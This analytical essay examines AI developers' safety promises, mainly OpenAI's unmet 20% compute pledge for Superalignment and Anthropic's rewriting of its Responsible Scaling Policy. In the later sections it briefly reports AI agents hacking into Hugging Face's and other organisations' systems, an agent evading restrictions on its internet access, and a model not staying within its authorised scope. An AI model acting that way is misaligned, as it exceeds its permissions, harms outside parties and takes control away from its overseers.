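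A fairer defence of the pledges is that they were meant to be temporary. The White House called them a first step towards law, and the companies had agreed to follow them only until regulation arrived. The Seoul commitments made safety frameworks normal for large developers, and lawmakers in several places have since made rules about them. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. That probably owes more to the deadlines than to the pledges, though legislators would have had less to build on if no company had written a framework first.

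In the meantime, researchers, campaigners and journalists did most of the public checking. They could attract attention, and Axios reported Tegmark's claim that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. There had been little interest in the survey at first, but five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. Still, no watchdog could require a reply. xAI, which had answered earlier editions, did not return the 2026 survey, and the institute could only record this and mark the company down.

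## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research

Watchdogs scored the White House and Seoul pledges mostly from what companies published. OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to safety research but did not publish how it divided that power, so only people inside the company could see whether the researchers received their share.

### The pledge and the end of the team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The new team would work on aligning systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI said it did not know how to control. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person,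 and then running it on a vast scale.

That plan needed a lot of computing power, or compute. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and Leike later called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool" in a New Yorker interview that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Researchers who joined or stayed because of the promise were in much the same position as the donor in the stakeholder dilemma, because they supplied their work before OpenAI decided whether to supply the compute.

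The team lasted just over ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, or how much of it would arrive each year.

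Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. The team had then lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Later reporting gives some support to the second account. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Leike had complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that she told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI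 reserved better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have resented how OpenAI treated them. But their accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI gave no figures in its public replies that contradicted them.

### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already responded to Leike's criticism in general terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that it was acceptable for safety work to delay releases. They also favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That may be a sensible research strategy, but OpenAI had promised the compute for research on controlling future systems.

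In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, five senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), he said OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. He also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team.

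This is only partly consistent with the original announcement. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all the compute to its Superalignment team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described its work on current problems, such as misuse and bias in ChatGPT, as separate. If any safety work counts, OpenAI could fulfil much of the promise with tests it would have run anyway.

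### How a fifth can become 1%

The senators overstated the promise in their question by leaving out the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post also blurred this limit by describing the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips OpenAI had not yet bought.

An example with invented figures shows how much the reading of the promise matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total doubled every year. The table shows how many chips safety research would receive under four readings, with their share of the company's total in brackets. The last row is in chip-years, where one chip-year is the work one chip does in a year.

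| Year of the pledge | All chips | A fifth of all chips | 20,000 chips throughout | 5,000 chips a year | Most in the final year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Second | 200,000 | 40,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Third | 400,000 | 80,000 (20%) | 20,000 (5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 1,000 (0.3%) |
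| Fourth | 800,000 | 160,000 (20%) | 20,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 300,000 (20%) | 80,000 (5.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, in which safety research gets a fifth of a growing total. That reading would provide 15 times as much compute as either of the last two, which treat the 20% as a fixed amount to spread over four years. Kahn's source mentioned both fixed-amount readings as possibilities. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

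The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. In the example, a team that received 5,000 chips in the third year would have 1.3% of the total and still be on schedule. The fact that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount doesn't prove it either, because an even schedule would have delivered only a little over 4% of that amount by the time the team closed. If the promise allowed most of the compute to come in the final year, OpenAI could not have broken its literal terms before July 2027.

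There is better evidence that OpenAI did not treat the promise as binding. Executives turned down the team's requests without saying when the compute would come, and Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, it could have told the team.

### A version that an outsider could verify

Using the same invented figures, OpenAI could have written:

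> By 5 July 2023 we had secured 100,000 chips of type Z. By 5 July 2027 we will use at least 20,000 chip-years on research into controlling AI systems smarter than people, with at least 5,000 each year. Slower chips count in proportion to their speed. Testing our current products does not count. An outside auditor will inspect our usage records and publish the amount within 60 days of the end of each year. If we fall short, we will pay outside researchers the market price of the missing compute. We will not change the terms for a year that has already begun.

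The first sentence fixes the base, and the yearly minimum would expose a breach by September 2024 instead of 2027. The rule about slower chips prevents the company from meeting its target with its worst hardware. If OpenAI didn't want competitors to know how many chips it had, the auditor could check the base privately and publish only the percentage delivered. Either way, the auditor would certify an amount, not just a management system as in Responsible Care.

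The payment might still be less than the developer's gain from breaking the promise. During a chip shortage, an hour of compute can be worth more to a developer than its market price, because the developer can use it to finish a product before a rival does.

Exact wording can also encourage waste. A team of 25 people might not have enough good experiments to use 5,000 chip-years of compute in its first year, and would have a reason to run bad ones to meet the target. This problem would be smaller if the team's leaders, but not the company's executives, could carry unused compute forward.

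### What employees can do about a broken promise

Unlike outsiders, employees knew what hardware they were using and which requests the executives had refused. But the promise was too vague to give them a clear standard to cite.

Employees could object internally, as Leike did, but the executives who heard the objection also controlled the budget. They could resign, which hurts a developer because few people have the necessary skills. However, someone who resigns loses access to the information that let them monitor the developer, and those who care most about a promise are probably the first to leave. Employees could also talk to a journalist, at some risk to their careers.

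In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that they could overrule its board by acting together, and they used that power to bring back the chief executive. Many employees own equity whose value depends on the company's commercial success, so as a group they are not neutral representatives of the public, even if some of them care a great deal about safety.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI could also use equity to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement that included a lifelong ban on criticising it, and that they could not acknowledge the agreement existed. According to Kahn, those who refused to sign would lose their vested equity, which they had already earned, and those who signed and then criticised the company could lose it too. Several of Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared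 losing their equity.

This equity could be worth millions of dollars. A separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity (Vox, quoted in mhlakhani, 2024). Gizmodo reported that some had only a week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, did not sign.

Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Some also doubted that Altman had not known about the provision. Business Insider noted that in April 2023 he had signed incorporation documents for the company that held the equity, which included clawback terms. He may not have read every clause, but he was still responsible for the terms.

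OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Kwon, who had signed the separation letter himself, told the senators that the company would not enforce such bans unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. The senators had also asked OpenAI to promise not to exclude critics from tender offers, where employees of a private company can sell their equity. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which doesn't answer the question, since critics could keep their equity but be unable to sell it. The commentator Gwern claims that OpenAI could still block such sales in July 2025.

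Confidentiality obligations also remained in force after the bans on criticism ended. A former employee may now say that OpenAI neglects safety, but the number of chips the company assigned to a team is presumably still a trade secret.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and no law yet addressed many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

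Politicians of both parties raised the issue. In August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman how OpenAI had changed its agreements so that staff could report concerns to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, 2024).

California's 2025 law on advanced AI (SB 53) made part of the letter's request compulsory. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for making certain disclosures, or use contracts to silence them. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and tell anyone who uses it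 what they are doing in response.

The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover a disclosure to a newspaper, which was how the public learned about the missing compute. A Superalignment researcher would also have struggled to show that refused requests for chips created a specific and substantial danger. Any harm from neglecting this research would come years later and be hard to trace to a budget decision.

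### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model launches and helped draft its safety framework. On 3 October 2026, shortly after resigning, he published an essay in the Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

He criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. His examples included a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices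 when unobserved, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few days earlier after poor results in internal tests, which is some evidence for this claim. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

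Robinson's complaint is harder to test than Leike's, because he was judging whether the company was careful enough, and well-informed people could disagree about that. But his work put him in an unusually good position to see any gap between the safety reports and what happened before each launch. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted attention but has little bearing on whether he was right.

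He had considered staying to press for change. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. The nuclear industry, one of his models of good practice, supports this conclusion, since its expert inspectors had the backing of insurers and a regulator that could close plants.

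### What the departures changed

The departures of 2024 brought the compute promise to public attention and led senators to question OpenAI about it. Press coverage of the departures also led the company to change its exit terms within weeks. Reporters had the written agreements, so OpenAI could not dispute their contents, and changing them cost it little. By contrast, the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the New Yorker, and the promise's wording left plenty of room to dispute whether OpenAI owed it yet.

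There is no public evidence that the departures led OpenAI to restore the resources. The team had already closed, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't measure how much compute the remaining researchers had. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as an apparent successor to Superalignment.

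The four years end in July 2027. Kwon's assurance that OpenAI was upholding the promise could still prove correct. But unless the company publishes its figures or lets an auditor see them, the public will again have to rely on employees who are willing to talk.

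## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic openly withdrew one of its best-known promises, whereas OpenAI says it is keeping its promise of computing power and outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind, even if its competitors continued. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a much narrower one that depends on what competitors do. It published its reasons and left the old versions of the policy online, so anyone can compare them. The dispute is over whether a developer may release itself from a safety commitment in this way.

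### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. Scaling means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic listed the security it would need before training an ASL-3 model and the safeguards it would need before letting anyone use one.

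Under this scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. To detect this, it would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set the warning level about sixfold below the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. A model just under the warning level in one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still remain below the dangerous level.

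If a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test had been too cautious, but only after designing a new test and amending the policy. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were in place.

Anthropic presented the pause as a central part of the policy. It wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

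The 2023 policy gave Anthropic two ways to relax its commitments. It could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. It could also loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

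Ordinary competition did not release Anthropic from its promise. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the catastrophic risk posed by another company's model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Judging its own models more leniently for that reason, it explained, could lead to a "race to the bottom".

### A footnote about rivals

Anthropic reversed that footnote in October 2024, in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company still promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready. But in a new footnote, it wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant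 effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Few readers probably noticed the footnote in which Anthropic gave itself permission to do what it had ruled out a year earlier. Anthropic told them in the change log that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It did not mention the footnote in the log's list of the most notable changes, which it reprinted in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Readers had to compare the two documents to discover the change.

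Anthropic was more open about other changes. In version 2.1 of its policy, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits several breaches from the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the short interval had encouraged rushed work.

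### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is largest for the most advanced models, which could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model be required to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, record and analyse all critical work on AI development inside the company, test its models and publish what it finds. It could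 do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Much of the policy is set out in two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving safety, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic set this goal, designed the comparison and graded the result, but it had published a deadline and a test in advance, which is more than OpenAI did for its promise of compute.

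Risk Reports, the other new documents, appear every three to six months and describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and its protections against them. Anthropic must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This standard differs from that of version 2.1, in which Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". A developer can reasonably think that a risk is unacceptable in itself and still believe that the benefits outweigh it, particularly if competitors would create much of the same risk anyway. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust has less power over amendments to the policy, on which the board only has to consult it.

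Anthropic still binds itself to a number of other things:

- It will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.
- It will not use employment agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.
- It will pay for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed the procedures, without judging whether they made its models safe, much like the certificate in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.
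- It will get an outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, if it has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions.

### The pause that remains

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

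A careless competitor that is close behind, or ahead, releases Anthropic from both promises. This table compares the three main versions.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Anthropic must pause training | Its safeguards for the next level are not ready | Its security for the next level is not ready | It has a clear lead, or all competitors are demonstrably careful, and its own safeguards fall short |
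| Effect of a careless competitor with a similar model | None, outside an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to pause |
| When Anthropic must publish an amendment | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has rewritten it more than once. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a model meets the definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

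Suppose AI tools doubled research productivity while a chip shortage slowed everything down, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic says this would not count as a doubling, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without the tools. It wants to detect when AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and a steady pace suggests that this has not happened. The definition is defensible, but it means the duty to pause could begin quite late.

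### Anthropic's argument

In the policy, Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. The old policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe, whether or not other developers did the same.
3. If Anthropic paused to do this and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
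4. Anthropic would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence how others build them.
5. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe, which would defeat the purpose of the promise.

Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It concludes that the best solution would be for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers and decide whether each one's safety case is adequate.

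Anthropic's argument resembles the competition dilemma between charities, in which a charity that is alone in keeping a standard ends up worse off, but that dilemma concerns how the charities themselves fare, while Anthropic's argument concerns everyone's safety. If Anthropic paused alone, the pause could be bad for Anthropic and good for the rest of the world. In that case, competition would explain why Anthropic wanted to withdraw the promise, but it wouldn't justify doing so.

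The argument needs a further comparison. Let *a* be the expected harm from Anthropic's own models that a pause would prevent. Let *s* be the harm it would prevent by making competitors feel less hurried. Let *b* be the harm it would cause, because less careful companies would take Anthropic's customers and its safety research would fall behind. The pause makes the world safer if

a + s > b.

If *a* is 3, *s* is 1 and *b* is 6, to use invented figures, the pause does more harm than good. But *b* should depend heavily on how long the pause lasts. If the missing safeguard takes three months to build, Anthropic might lose little influence, and *b* might be only 1. The pause would still prevent all the harm from releasing the model without the safeguard, so it would be clearly worthwhile. The argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that nobody knows how to build, such as protection against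 the best-resourced spies, and weak for safeguards that need a few more months of work, but Anthropic withdrew the promise for both.

Nobody can measure these quantities well, and Anthropic gives no estimates of them in the policy. The company also has a financial interest, because a pause would reduce its revenue whatever the effect on safety. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check it.

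The conditional promises suggest that Anthropic doesn't see itself as a player in the competition dilemma. Anthropic promises to hold back if its competitors are careful, but a player in that dilemma would have no reason to, because it gains by lowering its standard even when its rival keeps to it. The promise makes more sense if Anthropic would rather have every developer be careful than get ahead alone, perhaps because a catastrophe would ruin it too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player does best by doing whatever the other does, whether that is keeping the standard or lowering it. Such players need no penalty to keep a shared standard, but each must be confident that the others will keep it.

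That confidence becomes harder to reach as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic had five close competitors and, for each one, a 90% chance of having strong evidence that it was careful, the chance of having such evidence for all five would be 59%, assuming the cases were independent. At 70% each, it would be 17%. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions are met.

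### Objections to the change

Critics can say that Anthropic announced the policy as a commitment and earned trust because of it. Anthropic called it "a public commitment to a concrete framework", and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. People may have made decisions on that basis. The blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Amodei does not mention the pause, but some of those recruits probably had it in mind.

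Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. This is true, since even the first version contained a procedure for amending it. But in that version Anthropic also said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying its tests. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected the details to change but the duty to pause to remain. Although the amendment procedure allowed Anthropic to withdraw the promise, it does not show that people were wrong to rely on that promise.

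Another objection is that Anthropic could have foreseen the race. It clearly did foresee one, because it warned of a race to the bottom in the 2023 footnote and planned its finances for a pause. Anthropic could answer that it did not know how the race would go. It had hoped every leading developer would adopt a similar policy, and it had some reason to. Other developers made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024, and GovAI credits frameworks like Anthropic's with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

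This reply explains why Anthropic was disappointed, but a promise to pause alone matters only when other developers don't pause. If they had all adopted the same policy and kept to it, Anthropic's unilateral promise would have been unnecessary. Anthropic withdrew the promise because the situation in which it would matter had become likely. The better defence is that Anthropic was wrong in 2023 about what pausing alone would achieve, and that a company should correct such a mistake when it discovers it. Whether Anthropic was wrong depends on how *a*, *s* and *b* compare.

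Critics can also object that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional on rivals without giving up so much. Anthropic could reply that version 3.0 does contain conditional promises, but they are much weaker than the one it had already had for 16 months, in the 2024 footnote. The footnote required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a competitor that was creating serious risk. Version 3.0 lets it carry on unless it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Evidence about competitors is usually poor, so it matters a great deal that version 3.0 changed the default under uncertainty from pausing to carrying on.

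Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a limited time, such as three months, and then reconsider publicly. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and three months might not be enough to build the missing safeguard. But it would have preserved the promise for short pauses, which do the least damage to Anthropic's position.

### How OpenAI and Google allow for rivals

OpenAI and Google also leave themselves room to respond to less careful competitors, but OpenAI sets stricter conditions. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it rigorously confirms that the competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's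 February 2025 framework stated that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and listed no comparable conditions.

If a competitor released a model that helps novices make biological weapons, without any filter, OpenAI's promise to be more protective than that competitor would require very little, because almost any filter is better than none. The main remaining limit on OpenAI would be its condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. Google could argue that it no longer had to adopt a filter. Anthropic would have to keep its existing filter, because it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else does.

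So Anthropic's policy is the firmest of these for a danger that its safeguards already cover. The policies are harder to rank for more advanced models. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards as the default and requires the company to justify an exception, as Anthropic's 2024 footnote did. Anthropic now requires more explanation when it relies on the argument about competitors, including what it knows about their protections and what it has done to encourage regulation.

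### Amending a promise and breaking it

A developer breaks a promise if it acts against the terms in force at the time, and amends the promise if it changes the terms first. By this definition, Anthropic amended its promise to pause. There is no clear evidence that it ever trained or released a model when the policy required it to stop. In the policy's first year, Anthropic ran some tests late. These were minor breaches, and Anthropic disclosed them.

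The distinction is worth preserving because critics can respond to an open amendment. Anthropic's critics could quote the old text against the new one, whereas the firms whose emissions targets disappeared gave outsiders no explanation. But an amendment made just before the old terms would apply can have the same practical effect as a breach.

Anthropic has made some changes close to that point. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. According to the policy's change log, the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address. That reason may be sound, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is honestly correcting a standard or weakening one it was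 about to miss.

Anthropic also rewrote its policy in 2026 as its models were getting close to one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February, it said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do this, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, since Anthropic already had the necessary level of security and had begun to write the kind of risk analysis the policy required. The security requirement at the next threshold would have been harder to meet, because it included protection against state-backed thieves.

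Whether an amendment is legitimate should depend on notice, reasons and consent. Developers should give people who relied on the promise enough notice to react, perhaps 90 days, and should not apply the new terms to a model already in training. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A researcher who had joined because of the promise to pause could resign afterwards, but could not argue against the change while the old promise still applied, unless Anthropic had consulted its staff privately.

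Anthropic did much better at giving reasons. It plainly announced the change, explained why it was making it, and published the text. A fuller explanation would have described what had changed since 2023 and what evidence would lead Anthropic to restore the promise. Anthropic should also have told readers about the 2024 footnote when it added it.

Consent is the hardest condition to meet, because the people whom the promise protected cannot vote on changes to it. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the trust, so the party that made the promise decides whether to change it. Anthropic could give the trust the power to approve amendments instead. In April 2026, it let the trust order an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, but did not give it a veto over changes to the policy. Governments also have a claim to be asked. In version 2.1, Anthropic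 said the policy helped it satisfy its White House and Seoul commitments, so weakening the policy also changed how it would keep its promises to governments.

Requiring outside consent for every amendment would have slowed the correction of the three-month testing interval, and companies might promise less if they could not change their commitments later. A reasonable compromise would require outside consent only for changes that weaken a duty. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which changes those are, since in 2024 Anthropic's own list of notable changes omitted the most important one.

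### What the change cost Anthropic

Anthropic published the change itself, so *q*, the chance of detection in the reputation formula, was as high as it can be. Anthropic's loss then depended on how many people cared enough to take their money or work elsewhere.

Some people publicly criticized the withdrawal, including one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. But Anthropic kept its C+ in the institute's index, still the highest grade of any company. Developers face little penalty for weakening a promise when critics compare them mainly with competitors who promised less.

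Withdrawing the promise does not seem to have deterred investors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day on the stock market. This doesn't show that the withdrawal did the company no harm, still less that it helped. Demand for Anthropic's models could have raised its value despite some loss of trust, and it might have been worth even more if it had kept the promise. By the end of November, its value had fallen by about a third, to around $1.3 trillion, during a wider sell-off of AI shares. It would be just as mistaken to attribute that fall to a change made nine months earlier.

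If Amodei is right about why people join Anthropic, any harm from withdrawing the promise is more likely to appear in recruitment. Researchers could test this by comparing how Anthropic's offer acceptance rate changed after February 2026 with how its competitors' rates changed, and by asking departing staff why they left. Companies rarely publish such figures. So far, there is little public evidence that Anthropic has lost a measurable number of staff or customers because of the withdrawal, but outsiders would struggle to detect a modest loss.

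Customers probably had the least reason to leave. A business that uses Claude to write software benefits from having the latest model, so a pause would have inconvenienced it. For such customers, the income that depends on trust in the particular promise (*p*) may be close to zero, or even negative.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the rewrite, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed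 within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic went further on 30 November when, as Scripps News reports, it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It said it would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to do research on future ones. Amodei said the six-week delay was proactive rather than a response to a particular danger, and that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

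These decisions are evidence against the most cynical view of the rewrite, that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it never intended to slow down. They also slightly weaken Anthropic's argument for the change, because the company delayed training, and apparently thought the delay worthwhile, even though no agreement obliged every competitor to do the same. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and OpenAI had held back some of its own work that autumn. Nobody has tried an open-ended pause while competitors pressed on, which would be a much harder test.

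The pauses are harder to count as kept promises. Version 3.4 does not appear to have required Anthropic's six-week delay, because the duties to pause that remain in it apply only to highly capable models in particular competitive conditions. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Most of the summer's pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies and alarmed the public, so they look more like responses to failure than applications of a rule written in advance.

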